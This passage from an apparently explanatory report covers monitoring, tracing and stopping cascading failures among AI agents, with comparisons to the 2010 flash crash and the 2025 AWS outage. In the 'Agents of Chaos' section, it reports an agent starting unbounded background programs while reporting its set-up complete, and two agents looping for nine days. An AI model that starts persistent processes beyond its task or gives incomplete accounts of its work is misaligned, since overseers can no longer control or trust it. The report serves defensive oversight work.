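Operators could not explain much with a trace identifier alone. The table lists the other records that make loops and cascades visible, with examples from the invented retailer described earlier.

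| Record | What it allows | Use at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier and calling step | Following a task and counting what each step set off | Finding the forecast behind an order |
| Versions of the model, agent and instructions | Separating a common cause from a spreading error | Checking whether both agents went wrong after the hosted model changed |
| Credential used | Identifying who acted | Impossible until the two agents stop sharing one |
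| Source of each input | Connecting separate tasks that used the same file or data | Finding every order based on a misleading price list |
| Time, from synchronised clocks | Putting events in order and measuring delays | Checking whether prices rose before or after sales fell |

Pan and colleagues would add *exposure*, meaning the amount of work during which the failures happened, such as hours or tool calls. They illustrate this with test records for self-driving cars in California from 2017 to 2019. Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times higher. An agent's error count is also hard to interpret without the number of calls it made.

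Many logs keep only what agents produced and omit the inputs to each step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such omissions affect the diagnosis of failures, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. A language model searched each run's record for the part of the system responsible and the step at which the run went wrong. With full records, it found the right part in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs, these figures fell to 56% and 19%. Also removing the description of the system and its settings reduced them to 54% and 17%.

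### What tracing standards carry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names the fields that software should record when it creates or calls an agent. These fields include the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the data source, the model requested and the model that produced the response. Recording both models would help the retailer, whose contract specifies only the "latest" model, provided the supplier reports an exact version.

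Two of the records in the table are harder to get. The conventions make an agent's instructions and the messages it received optional, so a firm that accepts the defaults may lose the inputs that Chen and colleagues found so useful. A firm may have reason to leave them out, because messages can contain personal data and take up a lot of storage. The conventions' list of fields for creating an agent also doesn't include one for the credential. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for managing agents' network traffic on the Kubernetes platform, has proposed fields for the result of a permission check because OpenTelemetry defines none. The retailer could add its own field containing the credential's inventory number, but never the secret itself.

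The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. A firm that builds alarms on these fields should record which version of the conventions it uses, because a renamed field could make an indicator drop to zero even though nothing has improved.

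Agents also need a way to pass on the trace identifier. The July 2026 version of MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, fixes the names of three tracing fields (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One carries the identifier and the calling step, and the others carry extra details. According to a Model Context Protocol design document, the names were fixed because systems would not recognise each other's traces if some developers added a prefix to a name and others did not.

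Agents that communicate directly may use A2A, a protocol that Google introduced. A 2025 version recommends, but does not require, that both sides take part in tracing and send the trace identifier with their web requests. An optional extension adds a detailed record of each agent's steps. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes how a second agent's steps can appear inside the first agent's trace, but only if both agents support the extension.

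### Where traces break

The simplest breaks in a trace come from old or incompatible software. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has to modify internal code in version 1 of MCP's Python package to connect a tool server's records to the caller's trace. Version 2 passes the trace identifier without this change. A firm with both versions could have complete traces for some tools and none for others. It should therefore send a test request through every link on its map and check that the identifier arrives.

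Shared storage can break a trace in a less obvious way. Suppose a supplier uploads a price list on Monday and the purchasing agent reads it on Thursday to place an order. The upload and the order are separate tasks with separate identifiers, and only a record of the input's source connects them. The nightly sales dataset is even harder to trace because it merges thousands of sales into one file. The retailer can record which copy of the dataset was used for each forecast, but it can't determine which sale caused a particular order.

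A trace ends when an interaction passes through a market. When a customer leaves because of a high price, no identifier passes to the next shop, so the retailer's own traces would contain none of its five loops in full. Even between cooperating companies, an identifier helps only if someone is allowed to read the logs on both sides.

Firms can also break traces by keeping only a sample of tasks to save storage. If a firm keeps a random 10% of tasks and a loop passes through three tasks, the chance of keeping all three is 1 in 1,000. It would be better to keep the identifiers, versions and times for every task and the full text for only a sample. Differences between clocks can put events in the wrong order. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to arrive and the two systems' clocks differ by 200 milliseconds, the reply can appear to come before the message.

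### Fan-out and repeated cycles

*Fan-out* is the number of parts that act on one output. For a given step, it equals the number of steps that name it as their caller plus the number of later tasks that list its output as a source. The average can hide dangerous cases. If 99 messages each reach two agents and one reaches 200, the average is about four, so alarms should also be set on the largest values.

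Multiplying fan-out by the share of recipients that adopt an error gives the reproduction number. Xie and colleagues used records of which agents' outputs went into other agents' inputs to estimate how errors spread. The estimated chance that an error passed along a connection in one round ranged from 37% to 92%, depending on the layout. Agents that had adopted an error dropped it at a rate of at most 2.5% per round. The researchers could recognise these errors because they had planted them. In live use, nobody knows in advance which claims are false, so a firm can continuously monitor fan-out but not the share of recipients that adopt an error.

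Operators can find repeated cycles by tracing the chain of calls backwards and counting how often the same agent appears. An agent that sends a draft to a reviewer and gets it back twice has gone through two cycles, which may be normal. The alarm should depend on how many cycles that kind of task usually takes and on whether the work is progressing, for example whether the number of failed checks is falling.

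In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to create such cycles. Their agents, built with OpenClaw, ran continuously on separate virtual machines and had email, file access and accounts on the chat service Discord. A researcher who did not own the agents told two of them to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process.

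The researchers knew about this loop, so it doesn't show that an owner would have missed it, but many alarms probably would have. Sixty thousand tokens over nine days is fewer than 300 an hour, or a couple of paragraphs, which would hardly affect a bill. A check for repeated text would probably have failed too, because the agents moved on to designing a system for coordinating with each other. Since each reply arrived as a new chat message, ordinary tracing might also have treated it as a new task. The age of the conversation, or the number of replies since a person last wrote, would have been a much better indicator.

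In one test, Ash was asked to watch a file that changed whenever it was checked. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete. In another test, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but the confusion ended after about six minutes without intervention. Regularly listing background programs that have no end date would reveal the first problem, which would not appear in a log of messages between agents.

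At the start of the experiment, an owner thought that two agents were stuck in an endless exchange and shut one of them down. Shapira and colleagues later found that this was a false alarm, because a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. A display of who or what had triggered each message would have made this clear before the owner shut the agent down.

### Correlated actions

Agents that are supposed to be independent should not make unusual decisions on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Suppose two claims agents each reject 5% of valid claims. If their errors were independent, both would reject about 0.25% of valid claims, or 25 in 10,000. If staff find that both rejected 200 in 10,000, the overlap is eight times what would be expected by chance, and the correlation between their errors is (0.02 − 0.0025)/(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.37.

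When there are many agents, correlated behavior is easier to detect in their total activity than by comparing any two of them. Suppose that 100 shopping agents each have a 5% chance of changing supplier in a given minute. If they act independently, the number that switch has a variance of 4.75 and a standard deviation of about 2. An average correlation of 0.1 between pairs would be hard to notice by comparing two agents, but it multiplies the variance by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, and raises the standard deviation to about 7. A seller could see these larger swings in its own orders without knowing about the individual agents.

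Agents' activity may also change at the same time for ordinary reasons, such as a public holiday or the start of the working day. Comparing each minute with the same minute in previous weeks removes some of this effect. If a correlation remains, its timing can help identify the cause. If one agent's activity repeatedly changes a few seconds after another's, this suggests that the earlier agent influences the later one, directly or through something both can access. Simultaneous changes across the fleet more likely come from a model update or another shared dependency, which the version records should confirm.

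### The share of events triggered by earlier events

The last indicator uses only the times of events, so it can work where traces break. The statistician Alan Hawkes introduced the underlying model in 1971. A *Hawkes process* describes events that make further events more likely, like an earthquake and its aftershocks. It has three ingredients:

1. Some events arrive for outside reasons, at a background rate *μ*.
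2. Each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, and this effect fades.
3. Added up over time, the effect of one event is *n* further events on average.

At time *t*, the rate is the background plus whatever remains of the effect of each earlier event, at times *tᵢ*:

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *nβ*e^(−*β*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

The average delay before a triggered event is 1/*β*. Suppose agents' failures have a background rate of two per minute, each failure triggers an average of 0.6 more, and the average delay is 30 seconds, so *β* is 2 per minute. After a quiet period, the failure rate is 2 per minute. A failure raises it by 0.6*β*, or 1.2, to 3.2. Thirty seconds later, the extra 1.2 has faded to 0.44, so the rate is 2.44. Another failure at that moment would raise it to 3.64.

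In the long run, the average failure rate equals the background rate *μ* plus *n* times the average rate. If *n* is below 1, the average is therefore *μ*/(1 − *n*). In the example, this is five failures a minute, two from outside and three triggered by earlier failures. The triggered share is 60%, equal to *n*, the reproduction number. An estimate of *n* near 1 would mean that a small rise in outside failures could cause a very large rise in the total.

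Software usually estimates the model by finding the values of *μ*, *n* and *β* that make the observed times most probable. A rougher method needs only the number of events in each hour. If an hour is much longer than the typical delay, then:

*n* ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

In the example, the mean is 300 failures an hour. If the variance is 1,875, the formula gives *n* = 1 − √0.16 = 0.6. If the failures were independent and arrived at a constant rate, the variance would equal the mean and *n* would be zero.

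This method's weakness is that changes in the outside rate can look like triggering. Suppose no failure causes another, but the outside rate alternates between 200 an hour at night and 400 during the day. The mean is again 300, but the variance is 300 + 100², or 10,300, and the formula gives 0.83. A manager would conclude that earlier failures had triggered 83% of all failures, when they had triggered none. Analysing day and night separately would correct the mistake in this simple case.

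The same problem is central to a dispute about financial markets. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette applied the model to price changes in a heavily traded contract based on the S&P 500 share index. They estimated that the triggered share rose from about 30% in 1998 to more than 70% from 2007 onwards. That would fit the idea that automated trading made the market respond more to its own price changes and less to news.

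Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud disagreed the following year in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*. They let the influence of each price change fade much more slowly, so that one change could trigger others hours or days later. Their estimate was close to 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011, which suggested that the market had always been near the threshold and that automation had not moved it there.

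Filimonov and Sornette replied that such estimates could be an illusion. They showed that random events with no triggering can produce an estimate near 1 if the background rate shifts. In 2019, Spencer Wheatley, Alexander Wehrli and Sornette fitted a model with a changing background and rejected the claim that the markets they studied were at the threshold. Their approach seems sounder for an agent system too, because its workload also changes over the day. But a model that lets the background change very freely can misclassify a real cascade as a rise in background activity.

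A firm could therefore estimate *n* by the same method every week and investigate a sustained rise. It should not set an alarm at a universal value of *n*. The firm also has an advantage over people who study markets, because its traces record some of the causes. Among 1,000 traced failures, staff can count how many followed from an earlier failure. If 300 did (30%) but the model estimates 80% for the same events, the model's assumptions about the background rate or the delays are probably wrong.

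The model can also handle several kinds of parts, with a separate *n* for the effect of each kind on every other. These numbers form a table like the earlier one for agents and servers, and its largest eigenvalue again indicates whether a cascade can grow. Pan and colleagues describe a closely related model of a self-driving car's perception software. Researchers fitted it to errors injected in a simulator, and it fitted better than models that treated the modules' errors as independent. However, Pan and colleagues know of no long-running log of agents in real use that is detailed enough to estimate such a model.

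### How much time an alarm leaves

Suppose two agents are in a loop with the booksellers' gain of 1.268, but each round takes two minutes instead of a day. If a person needs 30 minutes to notice, log in and understand the problem, the loop goes through 15 rounds and the quantity grows about 35-fold (1.268¹⁵). An automatic limit at twice the normal level would trip on the third round, after about six minutes.

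The benefit depends on what happens when the limit trips. If it only sends a message to a person who then needs 30 minutes to respond, the quantity keeps growing and reaches 72 times its normal level. The table gives the same calculation for other speeds.

| Length of a round | Time until the limit trips | Level if a person acts 30 minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 times normal |
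| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 8 times normal |
| 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 72 times normal |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | About 2,500 times normal |

If the firm can tolerate ten times the normal level, an alert to a person is enough only when rounds last at least about four and a half minutes. Faster loops need an automatic response. The retailer's price loop takes about a day, so its staff have plenty of time to respond. Orders in its stock loop could take about 12 weeks to halve, so a limit set at that level would trip far too late. A slow loop needs a check on the trend over several weeks.

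### How many false alarms to expect

Automatic monitoring can easily produce more warnings than anyone can read. A firm that checks 1,000 links every minute makes 1.44 million checks a day. If only 1 check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the firm gets 144 false alarms a day, or one every ten minutes. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, someone has to work on them around the clock. With one real incident a week, only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real, and staff would soon have good reason to ignore them. One of the failures Reid and colleagues examine is oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene.

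Waiting for two bad readings in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but delays real ones by a minute. If false alarms were independent, their number would fall from 144 a day to about one every 70 days. But a slow network or a busy afternoon can affect several readings in a row. If a fifth of the false alarms last into the next minute, about 29 a day will remain.

Raising the limit often delays the alarm less than it seems, because a loop that has doubled will soon double again. In the two-minute loop, moving the limit from twice to four times the normal level delays the alarm by only six minutes, and ordinary variation is much less likely to reach the higher limit. The firm can also use its dependency map to choose what to watch. At the same false-alarm rate, monitoring the retailer's 23 links would produce about three false alarms a day.

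Limits that stop agents automatically need a lower false-alarm rate than those that alert staff, because 144 unnecessary stops a day would themselves be a serious failure. A firm can first run a proposed limit for several weeks with automatic stopping turned off and count how often it would have tripped.

### Finding the agent and step responsible

After an alarm, staff need to find where the problem began, a task researchers call *failure attribution*. Researchers give a language model the record of a failed run and ask which agent caused the failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When. The paper's best method identified the agent in 53.5% of cases but the step in only 14.2%.

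Newer models do better, especially at finding the agent. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested several on part of Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). On longer runs, averaging 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 found the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36%. On runs averaging nine steps, the figures were 67% and 51%. The percentages imply only 28 long runs, so the 36% represents ten correct answers, and the true rate could easily be much higher or lower.

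The most accurate method for finding the step that caused a failure first works out how the steps depend on one another. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used which earlier results, mark suspicious ones, and trace each back to its sources and forward to its effects. The model then chooses the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure. On Who&When, this identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%.

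| Study | Test | Agent found | Step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, with runs repeated | 220 failures with full records | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Long runs from Who&When | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, 184 failures | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, injected errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

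The much higher scores in the last row partly reflect an easier test. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro was built by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping only those that then failed, so each failure has one known cause. A model simply given the whole record found the right step in about 70% of these cases, compared with less than 20% on the original Who&When. A firm whose agents' failures often lack a single clear cause should expect results closer to those on the original test.

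Chen and colleagues' figures also depend on telling the model the correct answer to the task, which staff may not know during an incident. Without that answer, accuracy fell to 60.6% for the agent and 27.6% for the step. Their method could rerun part of the task to check a suspicion, which improved step accuracy by about three percentage points over reading the record alone. Rerunning would be harder in a live system, where it might place a duplicate order.

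People do not always agree on which agent or step is to blame either. When experts independently labelled Chen and colleagues' runs, their agreement score was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, out of a perfect 1. Definitions of blame also vary. If one agent invents a fact and a reviewer misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the reviewer when checking was its job. Under Deng and colleagues' rule, the blame could instead fall on the agent that invented the fact, and a firm may need to fix both.

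Zheng and colleagues found signs that accuracy could improve further when they trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small language models reading the records. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. This method requires access to the model's internals and a set of failures with known causes, so a firm that rents its model from a supplier could not use it alone.

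These studies all start with a run that has already failed, so they measure diagnosis, not how quickly anyone would notice a problem. They also assume that each failure has a decisive error. In the booksellers' price spiral, every step followed a sensible rule, so a method that looked for the first mistake might have picked the moment when the price began to seem absurd. Staff would diagnose a loop better by tracing it all the way round and comparing the size of the disturbance at the start and end of each round.

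### The Consolidated Audit Trail

A regulator looking for loops between firms would need records from all of them. The closest precedent is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in US shares and options. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed it in May 2010, less than three weeks after the flash crash, because exchanges and brokers kept separate records that investigators struggled to combine.

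Building it took more than a decade. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The system was not working by the first reporting deadline in November 2017, and in 2019 the exchanges replaced their contractor with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers. Brokers began to report in 2020, and full reporting of customer information did not start until 2024.

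Each firm in the system reports its own number for an order and the number it used when sending the order on. The central database joins these into a chain, so firms don't all have to pass on the same identifier. Brokers must also keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. AI companies could use a similar arrangement, with each keeping its own identifiers and reporting only how they connect.

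Early plans assumed the system would process about 58 billion records a day, but by the mid-2020s it was processing several hundred billion on an ordinary day. Its annual budget had reached roughly $250 million, not including what firms spent preparing their reports. At 400 billion records a day, that is about $2.50 per million records, so most of the expense comes from the number of records. Exchanges and brokers also fought over who should pay, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on sharing the costs.

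Critics, including SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, objected to the government collecting records of ordinary investors' trades without suspicion of wrongdoing, and warned that the database would attract hackers. In 2020, the SEC dropped the requirement to collect Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In 2025, it let firms stop reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers.

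Even this system is too slow to stop a crash, because firms have until the next morning to report. Regulators can use the reports to reconstruct what happened, but exchanges need their own limits to interrupt a crash.

An equivalent for AI agents would be harder to build in some ways. Share orders have a standard form and pass through a limited number of exchanges and brokers, while agents exchange free text through almost any service. Their messages may also include medical details or trade secrets. But a regulator could calculate fan-out, correlated actions and the triggered share of events without the text. Firms could report times, versions and connections for a few critical services, such as payments, and keep the messages in case investigators need them.

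## Stopping a cascade and restoring service

Seven measures can stop a cascade or a runaway loop. They range from a limit on requests, which acts in milliseconds and causes little disruption, to a full halt. Each works on some kinds of failure and breaks something else, so staff need to know in advance which to use and who may use it. The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 and the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025 are two well-documented tests of such measures. In both cases some automatic safeguards helped while others made the damage worse, though neither event involved AI agents.

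### Seven measures, from cheapest to most disruptive

| Measure | Failure it stops | What it breaks | Who needs authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Floods of requests and retries | Slows legitimate work at busy times | Owner of the service, in advance |
| Deliberate delay | Fast loops and irreversible mistakes | Slows every action of that kind | Manager of the process, in advance |
| Typed handoff | Missing or malformed information | Rejects unusual but valid requests | Owners of both systems, in advance |
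| Isolating a part | Spread from one faulty part | Everything that needs the part | Engineer on duty |
| Revoking a credential | Actions by a faulty or hijacked agent | Everything else that uses the credential | Engineer on duty |
| Rolling back to a saved state | Bad data, settings or model versions | Good work done since the save | Owner of the data or model |
| Full halt | A spreading failure with an unknown cause | The whole service | One named person on every shift |

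Limiting how often an agent may act slows a loop without changing its gain, while limiting the size of each change lowers the gain. If bordeebook's program could have raised its price by at most 5% a round, the price would have risen from $134.97 to about $1,600 after 51 rounds, instead of $23.7 million. The program would still have needed a price ceiling to stop the rise.

A deliberate delay gives people time to cancel an action, which matters most for payments and other steps that nobody can undo. But delays can cause swings, as they did among the shopping agents. It is safer to hold the action and then make the agent decide again from current information.

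In a typed handoff, like the form suggested for the misbooked flight, each field of a message has a fixed type, such as a date or an amount of money, and software rejects messages that don't fit. The receiving system also needs a safe way to handle a rejection, which Cloudflare's proxy lacked. The system can, for example, keep using the last valid input.

Isolating a part cuts its links but can leave it running, so staff can examine it. Its work then moves to other parts. If three services share a load and each runs at 60% of capacity, isolating one raises the other two to 90%. If each runs at 70%, isolating one would require 105% from the other two, so they fail too.

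Revoking a credential also stops any copies and helper agents that use it, even if staff cannot find them, but it does not cancel orders that other companies have already accepted. Similarly, a rollback restores the firm's own records but cannot recall an email or a delivery. Staff have to remove the cause before rolling back, or the restored system will read the same bad file again. If the fault began three weeks ago, they also need a backup from before then, because later ones contain the fault.

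A fast loop keeps growing while staff wait for permission to stop it, and that delay can do more harm than an unnecessary halt. One person on duty should therefore be able to stop the system alone, while restarting it can require several people to agree.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the crash in a joint report, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. The value of waiting buy orders for the E-mini, the most actively traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen 55% since the early morning.

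At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of another large order, when it sold partly by hand.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, were probably the first buyers. They rarely hold many contracts, so they soon began selling, often to one another. Their trades raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. In one 15-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

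The 9% rule roughly indicates when such a loop can sustain itself. If each contract the program sold changed hands *m* times in the next minute, the program would then sell 0.09*m* more for each one, so the gain would exceed 1 once contracts changed hands more than 11 times. This loop was only part of the crash, since the program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, while all longer-term sellers together sold more than 80,000. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2010) that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but worsened it by taking the last buy orders ahead of slower traders.

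At 2:45:28, after the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds. The exchange built this safeguard to stop a chain of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price falls to a set level. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, traders can submit new orders during the pause. Buyers did so, and the price stabilised and then rose, although the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon recovered, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

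Other pauses did harm. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far. Pausing made sense for each firm, but many did so at about the same time, and some withdrew completely. Some orders could then be matched only with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, and shares traded for a penny or for $100,000. In more than 20,000 trades, the price was at least 60% away from its level a few minutes earlier.

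The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening, which was a kind of rollback. During the crash, traders did not know which trades would stand. A firm that bought a share and sold it again could have only one of the two trades cancelled, and MarketWatch lists fear of this among the reasons firms held back. The SEC later approved more objective rules for cancelling trades. A company that might reverse its agents' orders should likewise tell its suppliers the rules beforehand.

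The market-wide halt, which US exchanges had introduced after the crash of 1987, was not triggered. It required a 10% fall, and the market fell about 9%, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges with advice from trading firms. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered the halt, because that threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

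Regulators and exchanges first paused trading for five minutes in any large company's stock that moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced these pauses with limits that block trades outside a price band, and they banned the placeholder offers. Under the revised market-wide rules, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall at any time stops it for the day.

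### Do market circuit breakers work?

The 7% limit stopped US share trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. The SEC agreed that they had done no harm. But in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the rules permanent, it called the evidence of calming inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was little earlier trading to compare with. Prices also usually swing most at the opening and then settle, with or without a halt.

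The halts worked well mechanically. All of the more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading in time, and staff of the exchanges and regulators had joined a shared call before each halt began. But about 5,000 options trades went through after the halt messages, and the exchanges had to cancel them. A firm that has never tested its own halt should expect more activity than this to get through.

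A circuit breaker can also create a feedback loop. Investors cannot respond to news during a halt, so some may sell before it starts. Their selling moves the price closer to the limit that triggers the halt, which gives others a reason to sell quickly too. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a breaker and finds that the breaker makes prices more volatile as they near the limit.

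*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article by Vereckey, reports that volatility and trading in E-mini data from 2013 to 2020 rose as the market neared the limit, which fits the model. The data alone cannot show that the breaker caused this, because prices usually get close to the limit only on turbulent days.

China's experience supports the concern. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% limit. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to news and did not stabilise the market.

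There is also evidence that traders do not rush to trade before a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), which represents the organisations that run these halts, studied March 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back just before trading stopped. The MWCB Working Group argued that neither the 7% nor the 13% limit seemed to attract prices, because prices had fallen past 7% after trading resumed without reaching 13%. But those price movements are weak evidence of what traders did before a halt.

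The evidence supports keeping a breaker for extreme conditions, but not setting a tight limit to calm ordinary swings. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests, from theory, that the magnet effect would be weaker if trading halted when volatility, rather than price, reached a limit. Limits also go out of date. The first US breaker, introduced in 1988, halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. By 1996, share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. A limit of 1,000 agent requests a minute would likewise become too tight as a firm added agents.

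### What carries over to AI agents

An exchange can pause all trading because every trade passes through it. Agents from different firms usually have no such common point, but within one firm, a tool server or shop system can act as one. It can refuse all changes for a minute while still letting agents read data so they can reconsider their plans.

Agents could rush to act before a limit too, although none of these studies tested for it. Agents that can see a shared allowance running out have a reason to use it early. Giving each agent its own allowance removes that reason. A firm could test for a rush by running the same tasks with the remaining allowance visible and hidden, and comparing the number of requests just before it runs out.

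Agents that pause independently could do as much harm as trading firms did when they paused independently. Suppose 50 retailers use purchasing agents that stop ordering whenever a supplier's price moves by 10%. After one mistaken price, the supplier could lose all 50 customers within a minute, even though each agent was following a cautious rule. Giving the agents different limits would at least spread out the withdrawals.

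Restarting also needs a plan. After a market-wide halt, US exchanges reopen each share with an auction that collects orders before trading resumes. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening like this because it stops traders racing one another. A firm's agents could similarly discard requests from before the halt, work out what they now need, and submit new requests in small batches.

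### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS rents computing services to other companies. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a failure in AWS's Northern Virginia region that began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through address records, which AWS updates automatically because there are hundreds of thousands of them.

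One program writes plans for the addresses, and three identical programs called Enactors put the plans into effect. AWS runs three so that the work continues if one fails. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another Enactor had installed a much newer plan. The slow Enactor replaced that newer plan with its old one. The faster Enactor was deleting old plans, and it deleted this one too, even though it had just come into use. That left the address empty and blocked further automatic updates, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

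| Time (Pacific) | What failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | DynamoDB | Its address was empty |
| 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. | Starting new rented computers | The system that manages them needed DynamoDB, then became overloaded |
| 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Some load balancers, which share out traffic | Health checks rejected working machines |
| 7:04 a.m. to 11:27 a.m. | Lambda, which runs customers' programs (its second failure) | Failed health checks had shut down computers it needed |
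| Until 4:05 a.m. the next day | Some Redshift data stores | They were waiting for replacement computers |

Engineers restored the address at 2:25 a.m., after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The main disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., so most of it came after the repair.

The longest delays began with the system that manages AWS's physical servers. It must renew a lease on each server every few minutes, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue, which AWS calls congestive collapse. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they emptied the queues by limiting new work and restarting selected machines.

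Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. After a ten-minute outage, 48,000 requests are waiting. The service has spare capacity for only 20 a second, so clearing them takes another 40 minutes. If it normally receives 90 a second, the backlog from the same outage takes 90 minutes to clear.

An overloaded service can also get stuck. With 48,000 requests in the queue, a new one waits eight minutes. If callers give up after ten seconds and send the request again, the service runs at full capacity but does almost no useful work, because it is answering requests that callers have already abandoned while their new ones join the queue. Operators can end this by emptying the queue and gradually admitting new requests.

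At AWS, the next backlog was in network settings. New computers could start by 5:28 a.m., but many waited hours for the settings they needed to connect. Health checks tested some of them before the settings arrived, found them unreachable, and removed working equipment from service, then restored it when a later check passed. This switching overloaded the checking system, which then triggered an automatic transfer of traffic that removed more capacity. Engineers solved the problem at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic transfer.

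AWS then switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove, to slow incoming work when queues grow long, and to test the recovery of its server-management system, which could handle normal work at this scale but not a restart.

### How protective automation makes a cascade worse

Retries are the most common example. If a request passes through three systems and each tries three times before giving up, one request can become 27 at the last system, just when it is failing. It is better to let only one system retry, with a longer and partly random wait each time. An AI agent may reword a failed request or try another tool, so a filter for identical repeats would miss these retries.

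Repair programs can also undo each other's work, as the Enactors did. Suppose one of the retailer's programs detects bad forecasts and restores version 4.1 of the forecasting model, while another detects an outdated version and reinstalls 4.2. They could keep reversing each other's changes even though both are following their instructions. Each program should check the current state at the moment it makes a change, and a third change to the same part within an hour should require a person's approval.

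Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) call such cases "protective system paradoxes" in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency. They warn that AI systems protecting neighbouring equipment could reinforce a disturbance instead of damping it. The evidence is thin. Only 23 of the 226 sources they kept after screening dealt with failures spreading between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. The mechanism is well established in ordinary software, but the review doesn't show how often AI systems cause it.

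Their most practical proposal is to measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment, including the time people spend interpreting an alert and getting approval. At AWS, the load-balancer errors began at 5:30 a.m., monitoring detected the health-check problem at 6:52, and the fix came at 9:36. Detection took 82 minutes and the response took 164, so better detection alone would have reduced only the shorter delay. Thapa and colleagues also find that high-level AI principles often leave out procedures operators need, such as how to quarantine a model, restore an earlier version or switch to a fallback.

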